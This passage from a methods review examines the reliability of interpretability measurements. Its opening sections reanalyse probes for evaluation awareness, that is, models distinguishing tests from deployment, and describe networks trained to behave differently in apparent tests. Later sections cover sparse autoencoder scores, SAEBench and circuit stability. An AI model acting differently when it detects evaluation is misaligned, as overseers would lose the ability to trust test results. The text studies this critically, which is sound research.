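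The meaningless directions scored 70% to 116% of the values Manek published for the four Qwen2.5 networks. There were eight comparisons, two per network, because Manek's released code contains two prompt layouts and no record of which one produced the published numbers. In two of the eight, the meaningless directions scored higher than the real one. With one layout, only one network's published score was more than two standard deviations above the control. With the other, two different networks' scores were, so no network exceeded that threshold with both layouts.

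The largest network's published score, 0.190, was below the control's score under both layouts (0.220 and 0.203). Noël adds that the score is hardest to determine for this network because its AUROC is almost the same over many layers and a rebuilt direction did not match the released one.

Meaningless directions do so well largely because of the test set. Its testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while its deployment prompts are real requests from users. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" marked the testing prompts, and "write" and "message" marked the deployment prompts. The AUROC fell to 0.515 when the labels were shuffled, and prompt length alone gave 0.595.

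A classifier that has learned the right words ought to succeed, but it is less obvious why an arbitrary direction should. The reason is that the two groups differ in many directions at once. Let δ be the difference between the groups' mean activations, Σ the covariance of the activations within a group, and *d* the number of dimensions. Along a random direction, the expected squared gap between the groups is |δ|²/*d*, and the expected variance within a group is tr(Σ)/*d*, where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. Dividing the first by the second gives

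squared separation ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

The number of dimensions cancels out of the formula, so if the groups differ enough overall, a random direction can separate them even in a very large activation space. For Noël's networks, the formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the observed average was 0.599. Taking the best of 24 to 36 layers raises the score further. The formula explains only the rough size of the effect, since it predicts differences between networks that did not appear.

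Measuring the AUROC's distance from 0.5 can also give high scores to directions that point the wrong way. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) lists the AUROC at every layer of six networks. In Phi-3 Medium, the highest value is 0.73 and the lowest is 0.22. Because 0.22 is further from 0.5, it would become the network's score, even though the deployment prompts at that layer usually lie further toward "test" than the testing prompts do.

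Nguyen and colleagues had also compared their probe with random directions, which averaged 0.517 against the probe's 0.816. They tested the random directions only at the layer they had already chosen for the probe, which made the comparison easier for the probe than Noël's. Still, 0.816 is far higher than anything Manek's method gave for the small Qwen2.5 networks, and the probe may well beat a stricter control. Noël's percentages may not hold for a network ten times as large, so they would need to be measured there.

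Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's format from its purpose, using Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual user requests, labelled 94.5% of user requests as tests after a language model rewrote them as benchmark questions. It labelled none of the test items written conversationally as tests. After training on both purposes in both formats, the classifier mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognized all the conversational test items.

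The second result suggests that the activations contain information beyond format, though perhaps not about testing. All the user requests, rewritten or not, came from one collection of chats, and the test items came from other collections, so the retrained classifier may have learned to recognize the source.

Matching the prompts used to build a direction doesn't remove irrelevant differences from the test set. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, which should keep such differences out of the direction. But it evaluated the probe on existing datasets such as WildChat, which contains real conversations, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. A direction that responds to format could still separate these datasets.

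### The two published trends

Noël also reanalysed the two studies of network size, using data both groups had released. For Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 networks, the correlation between score and size was +0.600. Larger networks tend to have more layers, which gives them more chances to produce a high score by luck. Noël estimated how much searching across layers raises each network's score and subtracted it, which left a correlation of +0.561. The trend therefore remains after the one correction Noël could apply. Testing it against meaningless directions would have required the original contrasting prompts and new runs on networks with up to 70 billion parameters.

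Even with the published correlation, size accounts for only 36% of the variance in scores, so "predictably" is a strong word. With 15 networks, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of +0.561 runs from about 0.07 to 0.83.

The trend also depends on leaving out Qwen. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 networks but excluded them from the main analysis because the networks did not follow the trend and because other researchers had reported benchmark questions in Qwen's training data. Noël points out that contamination is a property of the network, so its effect should appear with any framing, but the small Qwen networks outscored the large ones under only half of the 36 pairs. Manek tested for memorization by giving networks the first 60% of a test question and comparing their continuations with the real ending. The overlap was low for all 11 networks, which weakens the case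 for excluding Qwen but does not rule out subtler contamination.

Manek's main claim was that the best layer moves from late in the smaller Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 networks to early in the larger ones. Noël found that the best layer is poorly determined because many layers have nearly the same AUROC. Resampling the items moved it across 26% of the network's depth in the median case and 83% in the worst. Noël concludes that the data can't establish the shift, and recommends reporting how often each layer comes out best instead of naming one.

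The shift could still be real, because the reported positions of the best layer cover almost the whole depth of the networks, much more than the best layer typically moves under resampling. Chaudhary and colleagues also found the best layer very early in two large networks, at layer 3 in Gemma-3-27B and layer 2 in Qwen-2.5-32B. But their method and test set were nearly the same as Manek's, so the agreement could come from a shared bias. Manek had already acknowledged relying on a single test set and having no Qwen network between 7 and 14 billion parameters, where the shift seems to occur.

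Two of the released score files also seem to have layers and items swapped, and the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is correct. Noël contacted both groups about this, but neither appears to have published a reply by early December 2026. In September, a month after Noël's paper, Singh and Chaudhary repeated the claim that evaluation awareness scales predictably, citing the 2025 paper but not Noël's. Their results fit a format explanation for small networks. In networks with under 5 billion parameters, about 90% or more of the written reasoning about whether a prompt was a test pointed to the prompt's formatting or artificial content, compared with 60% to 66% in the two largest networks, which had 12 and 14 billion parameters. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect what a network computes.

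### How far the 0.8% can be taken

Noël's four main networks belong to one family and differ in size by a factor of about 14. Similar networks leave little variance to find, whatever the quality of the probe. When Noël repeated the analysis on two other families, the network's share grew:

| Family | Networks | Network's share of variance | Ranking coefficient | Range of correlations with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
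| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.012 | −0.988 to +0.939 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.067 | −0.622 to +0.999 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 13.1% | 0.263 | −0.843 to +0.995 |

The coefficient for Qwen2.5 differs from the earlier 0.018 because Noël recalculated it the same way as the others. In all three families, the interaction between network and framing was larger than the network component, and the coefficient with one pair of framings was far below 0.80. But with so few networks, the exact shares are very uncertain. On OLMo-2, ten pairs of framings would be enough to reach 0.80.

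The coefficient is even more sensitive in comparisons between families. For seven networks from three families, Noël calculated a coefficient of 0.00002. Adding the three SmolLM2 networks raised it to 0.640. Noël rejects the higher value because the SmolLM2 networks are all small, so an apparent difference between families could be a difference in size.

The wide range of correlations is weaker evidence than it looks. If the scores of four networks were unrelated to size and followed a normal distribution, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely. Thirty-six independent draws would typically run from about −0.95 to +0.95, which is very close to the range Noël found on Qwen2.5. Both published correlations fall inside Noël's range, but this means little because the range covers 96% of possible values.

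Noël recognized part of this problem and tested whether the trends were noise by calculating each one separately on two halves of the scoring items. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.874 after adjustment for the smaller samples, so each pair of framings has a repeatable effect on these four networks. Four networks are too few to show whether a pair would produce the same trend in others.

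Repeatability matters because noise can produce apparent interactions in small designs. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, ran a similar analysis on what language models say they prefer, using five ways of asking. Of the variance that distinguished one model from another, 87.6% depended on the way of asking. Hung also ran the calculation on simulated data in which the way of asking had no effect, and the 95th percentile of the results was 36.5%. The real result is well above that, but comparing it with zero would overstate the effect.

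Another objection is that Noël designed the framings instead of sampling them from published work. Twelve deliberately varied framings may differ more than the prompts researchers would normally choose. The published method also averages over about 200 questions, so it already includes some variation in wording. In Noël's data, a single item recovers a direction almost exactly with the designed framings (cosine 0.9925), but gives a similarity of only 0.138 with Manek's questions. The framing component could therefore be quite different in size for the published method. It would probably not be negligible, since the six sets that Nguyen and colleagues tried produced AUROCs up to 0.187 apart on a single network.

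Networks may still be able to tell tests from ordinary use, since an unreliable score can come from a poor measurement of a real property. Noël does not claim that they can't. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes two networks that do respond to the distinction, because researchers trained them to use Python type hints, a programming notation, more often in apparent tests. Probes built from prompts unrelated to programming detected the distinction in the networks' answers to programming tasks, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71, even after the researchers had removed every detected mention of testing from the networks' written reasoning.

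## How much of a sparse autoencoder's score comes from the way it is evaluated?

Researchers mostly use SAE scores to compare SAEs trained on the same network and find out which training recipe gives the most interpretable dictionary. In these comparisons, the dictionary is the object of measurement. The facets include the texts, the language models that write and grade the descriptions, and several random choices. One of these choices is the seed that sets the SAE's starting weights, which is chosen before any grading.

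### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same network and data and changed only the random seed. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, those with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. The seed also mattered in other layers, in two other language models and with several kinds of SAE. It mattered less for SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, which keep only the most active latents at each token. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to break down activations rather than a complete list of the features a network uses.

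The 30% depends on what counts as a latent in common. The usual method pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine similarity between their directions. This can understate the agreement, because two dictionaries may cover the same plane with different pairs of directions, leaving no latent with a close partner. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, reports that Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this, with subspaces reproducing across seeds where single latents do not.

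Matching by direction can also overstate the agreement, because two latents can point the same way but be active on different tokens. Li therefore compared what happens when each latent is missing, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that process images. Li subtracted one latent's contribution at a chosen layer and recorded the change in the network's output, then did the same with its partner from another seed. If the two changes are δ₁ and δ₂, the error of the match is

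error = Σ|δ₂ − δ₁|² / Σ|δ₁|²

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, so a partner whose effect has the right direction but half the size only just passes. Li tested three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, with 2,560 pairs in each. The share that passed ranged from 12% to 70%, and no pair passed when Li shuffled the partners.

A similar error, calculated at the edited layer itself, depends on more than the latents' directions. It equals 1 + *r*² − 2*rc*ρ, where *c* is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across tokens, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. For two equally strong latents, the error stays within 0.25 only if *c* × ρ is at least 0.875, so two cosines of 0.9 are too low because their product is 0.81. Li added this rule after seeing the first results,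 and it predicted the outcome wrongly for at most 1.3% of the pairs in any setting. Nobody has yet shown that language models give similar pass rates.

A score for one latent therefore applies only to one trained dictionary, and a researcher who retrains the SAE may have no corresponding latent to score. An average over many latents could still be reproducible.

### How reproducible is the score of one latent?

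Even when the dictionary stays the same, a latent's score depends on how researchers obtain it. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 250 latents in most experiments. A language model graded the description of each latent in four ways:

- *Simulation:* the grader predicts how active the latent is, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
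- *Detection:* the grader sorts passages into those that activate the latent and those that do not.
- *Fuzzing:* the grader judges whether marked words are the ones that activate the latent.
- *Purity:* the grader rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, and the score measures whether the latent is most active on the passages that do.

van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time. They used four collections of text (a general one called the Pile, web pages, Wikipedia and computer code) and five random draws of ten passages from each latent's 100 most activating ones. They also used two explainers, meaning the models that write the descriptions, and three paraphrases of each description. For comparison, they scored three types of SAE on each network: a standard one, a BatchTopK one, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch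 of tokens, and a Matryoshka one, which contains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

The table shows how the variance divides among these sources, in percent.

| Network | Metric | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | SAE type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia | Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia | Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
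| Pythia | Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus | Simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus | Detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus | Fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus | Purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

These values come from the paper's table of components. Its text sometimes gives different figures, such as 59% instead of 50% for draws in simulation on Pythia, and 11% instead of 15% for SAE type in detection on Apertus. Both sets of figures support the main result, that the four procedural choices together account for more variance than SAE type for every metric on both networks. However, this result is easier to get because it compares the sum of four sources with a single one. In detection on Apertus, for example, SAE type accounts for more variance than either the explainer or the paraphrase.

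Each row adds up to about 100% without the term for differences between latents in the paper's formula, so the percentages are shares of the variance from these five sources only. The formula has no interaction terms, so the percentages can't be used to tell whether a new corpus raises all the scores together or changes which latents score highest.

The intraclass correlations do show how stable the differences between latents are. Each cell gives the value for Pythia and then for Apertus.

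| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a latent's description barely changes its score, except in fuzzing, but testing the description on new passages changes the score a great deal. When descriptions were paraphrased on Apertus, about nine of the ten best latents stayed the same. Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and graded the descriptions, which may make the paraphrases look more interchangeable than they are. Under simulation on Pythia, the ten best latents from two draws of passages overlapped slightly less than two random lists of ten out of 239 would, which have 0.4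 latents in common on average.

For one latent on Pythia, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Its detection score was 0.650 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the passages used for grading, and that checking whether descriptions agree can't reveal it.

Some of the disagreement between corpora may reflect real differences in what the latents respond to. As van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge, a latent that scores well on the Pile and badly on computer code may be specific to ordinary prose, though they also report poor agreement between the Pile and the similar web-page corpus. Detection scores are also coarse. Each test uses ten activating passages and ten others, with yes-or-no answers, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, about the standard deviation between latents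 in the experiment on draws. Longer tests would probably raise the correlation without any change to the latents.

### From one latent to a whole dictionary

Papers that compare SAEs usually report an average over latents, and the shares for single latents do not carry over to it. Suppose researchers average over *L* latents and then repeat the measurement with another corpus or draw. The variance of the average is

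V(*c*) + [V(*lc*) + V(*e*)] / *L*

V(*c*) is the variance from shifts that affect all latents alike. V(*lc*) is the interaction variance, which comes from changes that differ between latents, and V(*e*) is the remaining variance. Averaging over 250 latents divides V(*lc*) and V(*e*) by 250 but does not reduce V(*c*).

Detection shows the benefit of averaging. A single latent's detection score was hardly reproducible across draws, but the average over latents stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 on Pythia and between 0.599 and 0.604 on Apertus. Simulation behaved quite differently:

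| Average simulation score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

If the draws for different latents were independent, averages over the 239 latents on Pythia would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, but the actual figure is 0.24. The two rows also rise and fall together, with a correlation above 0.99, although they come from different networks and dictionaries. Purity shows the same pattern. Something in the procedure must therefore have shifted all the latents at once. Each seed may have picked the same ranks from every latent's list of 100 passages, so that a whole draw got easier or harder passages. The large shares for draws in simulation and purity may then reflect these five draws more than random sampling in general. But a common shift can't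 explain why the top ten latents changed, so draws also reorder the latents.

The same arithmetic explains why automated interpretability scores were very stable in another study. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one SAE five times with different seeds, using a test much like detection. Each score was an average over 1,000 latents, and the five scores had a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of only 0.004.

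Chanin's standard deviation of 0.004, multiplied by the square root of 1,000, implies that single latents' scores varied by roughly 0.13. In van der Ben and colleagues' data, detection scores on the Pile had standard deviations between latents of 0.09 on Pythia and 0.15 on Apertus. The variation between latents is therefore similar in the two studies, and Chanin's result is stable because it averages over 1,000 of them. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents every time, the standard deviation fell to 0.002, so a good part of the small remaining noise came from the choice of latents.

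Chanin's 0.004 covers only the choices that change with the seed. The source of the text, the explainer and the grader stayed the same. On Pythia, average detection scores ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora, a difference of 0.033. Chanin considers a difference of 0.016 between two single runs enough to call one SAE better than another. If two papers use different corpora, that alone could shift their scores by about twice as much.

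If one paper grades both SAEs on the same corpus, the corpus affects the comparison only if it shifts one score more than the other. Van der Ben and colleagues did not estimate this interaction because they varied the corpus for only one type of SAE. Their results are therefore strong evidence against comparing scores across papers, but weaker evidence against comparing them within one paper.

A factor can also account for little of the variance and still make a clear difference to the averages. SAE type accounts for only 2% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, but the standard SAE averaged 0.756 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.602. With about 250 latents each, the standard error would be about 0.03, roughly a fifth of the difference. The comparison uses only one trained SAE of each type, so another training seed might change the result.

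On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.700 in detection and the Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.619. However, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.617 in the experiment on explainers, which used the same corpus, explainer and grader. BatchTopK's apparent lead of 0.08 may have come from which latents each experiment included.

### Auditing a benchmark suite

Automated interpretability is one of several scores in SAEBench, the most widely used suite for comparing SAEs. Chanin audited six of its evaluations. Two, sparse probing and sae-probes, train a probe on only a few latents and measure how well it classifies texts, for example by language. Sae-probes uses 113 datasets, compared with 5 for sparse probing, and chooses the probe's settings by cross-validation. RAVEL tests whether researchers can use latents to change one fact in a network's output, such as a city's country, without changing others.

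The remaining two evaluations remove latents and measure the effect on probes. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe for an attribute such as profession, trained on data in which profession and gender always go together. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and compares the damage to that probe with the damage to probes for other professions. Both scores depend on how many latents are removed, and the standard setting is 10.

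Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on one SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Any variation between runs had to come from the evaluation. To call a difference between two single runs reliable with 95% confidence, it must exceed 2.78 × √2, or 3.93, times the standard deviation. (The factor 2.78 allows for estimating the standard deviation from only five runs.)

| Evaluation | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
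|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the average score. Results were broadly similar for three other SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. RAVEL's "disentangle" score is steady even though, in Chanin's results, it equals the average of the "cause" and "isolation" scores, each of which varied by almost 0.02 between seeds. Those two scores must therefore have moved in opposite directions.

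Chanin next tested the scores' validity as well as their reliability by training two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs and scoring each at 28 checkpoints during training. Training should improve an SAE, so a score that falls throughout probably measures something other than the SAE's quality. Most scores rose, but TPP fell for all four SAEs when it removed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the standard setting of 10. A researcher who relied on either score could conclude that an SAE was better early in training than at the end.

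Chanin then tested how well the scores separate similar SAEs, which is what developers usually need them to do. The test used four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds and scored nine saved copies of each run, which gave 108 scores per metric. The table shows how much of the variance in each metric's scores comes from the variant, the training seed and the saved copy.

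| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Saved copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 latents | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

These shares are not corrected for noise, so they are above zero even when the variants are equally good. Chanin set the threshold at 20%, which fewer than one in a thousand variant shares exceeded in simulations of pure noise. Only seven of 34 metrics passed. Four of them are basic metrics such as reconstruction error, which don't measure whether a person could understand the dictionary. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's disentangle score.

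Even the seventh is doubtful, because the simulation treated all 108 scores as independent although each training run contributed nine. If seeds account for 26% of the variance, averaging over three seeds still leaves about 9%. The 25% for RAVEL is nearly three times that, but with four variants and three seeds, a ratio that large would occur by chance in roughly one experiment in ten. Reconstruction error and sae-probes easily pass this stricter comparison.

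The audit may also be too harsh on the metrics. The share for saved copies includes real improvement during training, so any metric that detects this improvement has a lower share for the variant. And the four variants may have been almost equally good, leaving little difference for a metric to detect. Rankings by different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44 across the more varied SAEs of the first panel, compared with 0.08 across the four Matryoshka variants.

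### Activations with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin checked the metrics on artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, which Chanin had built with a colleague. Its true features are 16,384 random directions, most of them arranged in trees where a feature can be active only if the one above it is. To create an activation vector, the program picks a set of active features, multiplies each by a random strength, and adds them together with a constant.

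Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on these vectors, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. Training did not use the true directions. Chanin then paired latents with true features one to one and measured each SAE's quality by the average cosine similarity within pairs. A good metric should rank the SAEs in an order similar to the one this measure gives.

With 16 latents, sparse probing had a rank correlation with this measure of 0.49 on single-feature tasks and 0.87 on tasks that combined several features. It was less useful for telling good SAEs apart. On the single-feature tasks, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

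TPP at the standard setting had a correlation of −0.03, so it was essentially uninformative about this kind of quality. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents removed, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. Chanin also built an ideal dictionary from the 4,096 most frequent true features, with exactly the right activations. It scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR, even at the standard setting.

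Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP. In other versions of the artificial data, SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, which Chanin counts as a further failure. But each version had only five trained SAEs, and rank correlations from five points vary widely by chance. The falling scores during training and the low rank of the ideal dictionary are better reasons to avoid SCR.

Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so the artificial data can't validate them. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the latents' directions. Chanin still tested for one specific weakness by shuffling the directions so that each latent had the wrong one. The average automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, and the two kinds of probing barely changed either. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, SCR from 0.208 to about zero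 and RAVEL's disentangle score from 0.697 to 0.290. A good description of when a latent is active is therefore no evidence that its direction is meaningful in the network, and SCR and TPP detect at least this gross error.

### The token at which a latent is ablated

Ablation tests a latent's direction directly, because it subtracts the latent's activation times its direction from the network's activations. Researchers usually measure the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how much the network's next-token predictions change. They usually measure it at the token where the latent is most active, and that token can differ between SAEs.

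Noël first checked this on six SAEs that Google released for Gemma 2 2B, pairing latents with similar directions. Depending on the two SAEs compared, 30% to 48% of the latent pairs were most active at the same token. In two comparisons that Noël examined more closely, the share was only 52% and 60% even for latent pairs whose directions had a cosine above 0.9.

To test how much the choice of token affects a comparison, Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and six on Gemma 3 1B. Each had one difference in training, such as a lower learning rate, half as many active latents or a different order of texts. For each model, Noël then measured the same latents in all six SAEs, first at each SAE's own preferred tokens and then at tokens common to all six.

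With separate tokens, the interaction between latent and dictionary accounted for 7.6% of the variance on Gemma 2 and 11.9% on Gemma 3. With shared tokens, it fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries about a latent therefore came from measuring it on different tokens. The generalizability coefficient for ranking latents also rose, from 0.738 to 0.869 on Gemma 2 and from 0.634 to 0.767 on Gemma 3. Noël does not treat this increase as separate evidence, because a smaller interaction automatically raises the coefficient.

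These figures cover only the 93 latents on Gemma 2 and 53 on Gemma 3 that were active at a common token in all six SAEs. Across all sampled latents, the interaction with separate tokens was 18.4% on Gemma 2 and 24.8% on Gemma 3. Noël used the lower starting values so that both measurements covered the same latents. The excluded latents are those whose preferred tokens vary most, so the choice of token probably matters more for a typical latent than the main result suggests.

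The result also depends on how the shared tokens are chosen. Noël's main rule selects tokens where even the least active of the six SAEs responds strongly, which favors places where the SAEs already agree. A second rule also allowed tokens that only one SAE ranked highly, as long as the latent was active there in all six. Under this rule, the interaction was again 0.0% on Gemma 2 but 6.3% on Gemma 3, the smaller network. Part of the improvement on Gemma 3 therefore came from selecting tokens where the SAEs already agreed.

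More text does not solve the problem. When Noël increased the evaluation text from 96 to 1,536 passages, the share of latents with the same preferred token in two SAEs fell from 18.1% to 10.0% on Gemma 2 and from 13.6% to 9.4% on Gemma 3. More passages offer more tokens at which a latent might be most active. A token shared by both SAEs is also not necessarily representative. In an earlier analysis of Gemma 2 with separate tokens, differences between tokens for the same latent and SAE accounted for 67.4% of the variance, so a reliable estimate needs several tokens per latent.

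The size of the intervention can also change a result. Noël compared rarely active latents in a trained SAE with similar ones in an untrained SAE. The trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones, but 1.69 times after Noël divided the effects by the size of the change made to the network's activations.

All six SAEs on each network started from the same random weights, because Noël's analysis compares latents by number, such as latent 500 in one SAE with latent 500 in the others. With separate seeds, latents with the same number would usually be unrelated, and, as Paulo and Belrose found, many would have no counterpart at all. A shared start does not guarantee that a latent keeps its meaning through training. However, if many latents had come to mean different things in different SAEs, an interaction should have remained after Noël fixed the tokens, at least among the latents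 that stayed in the analysis.

The common starting point also makes these SAEs more alike than the ones researchers normally compare, so the 0.0% does not show that SAEs from different seeds would agree when measured at the same tokens. Noël's SAEs were also trained on only 12 million tokens, compared with billions for Google's. Google's SAEs can't be used to test the result because they differ in seed as well as in size and sparsity. Researchers would have to train a larger set from one starting point to see whether the result holds at full scale, and match latents across separate starting points to see whether it holds between seeds.

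## Why do different analyses find different circuits in the same network?

The most common methods for finding circuits train nothing and leave the network's weights unchanged, unlike SAEs, which can differ because each is trained from its own random start. When two of these circuit analyses return different circuits for the same network, the difference must come from the inputs, the analysts' settings, or the network containing more than one valid circuit.

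### How edge attribution finds a circuit

Circuit methods treat the network as a graph. In most language models, the nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word separately. An edge connects one component to a later one that takes its output as input. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 156 such components and 32,491 edges.

The researcher first chooses a behavior and writes pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. A standard choice is indirect object identification, where the network should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The corrupted version has the same form but no longer singles out Mary, for example because a third name replaces the second "John". Running the network on both versions gives every edge a clean value and a corrupted value.

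An edge's score is the change in the output when that edge alone carries its corrupted value:

score(*e*) = *Y*(clean input, edge *e* corrupted) − *Y*(clean input)

*Y* could be how strongly the network prefers "Mary" to "John". Calculating this exactly takes two runs per edge, or about 65,000 runs for a single sentence. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores from a few runs:

score(*e*) ≈ (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient of *Y* with respect to the edge

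The estimate assumes the output changes linearly between the two values. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, much as Integrated Gradients does for pixels.

The researcher then averages each edge's scores over the dataset and keeps the edges above a threshold. Finally, the researcher tests the circuit's faithfulness by giving all the other edges corrupted values and checking whether the output still matches the full network's. A strict test leaves only the selected edges clean, but many studies also leave clean every other edge that comes out of a selected component. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the looser test raised the accuracy of one partial circuit by 85 percentage points.

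### Changing the inputs and the settings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much circuits depend on these steps in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, where the network has to name a year later than the one in the prompt.

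An edge's importance varies a lot between inputs. On GPT-2 small, the exact scores of an edge typically had a standard deviation of about half their mean, and for EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 inputs reduces a standard deviation equal to the mean to a standard error of 10% of the mean. But a threshold on the average score determines whether an edge is included in the circuit, so a small error is enough to add or remove an edge whose score is close to the threshold.

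To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues created 100 datasets by resampling the original inputs with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average overlap between two circuits, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them.

| Task | Network | Resampled data | New datasets | Paraphrases |
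|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
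| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

GPT-2's circuit for agreement has only one edge, so its perfect overlap means little. Excluding the agreement task, average overlap is 0.43 for resampled data, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is above 0.8, and only the one-edge circuit meets that threshold.

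Oddly, resampling the same data changes circuits more than generating new data does. Something else probably differed between the experiments, because the circuits' errors differ too. On the indirect-object task, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full network on 66% of inputs after resampling, but on only 15% with new datasets. The high errors also weaken the evidence of instability, since there is little reason to expect two circuits to be similar if neither reproduces the behavior. GPT-2's circuits on the same task are a fairer test because their error under resampling was only 11%. Their overlap was 0.67.

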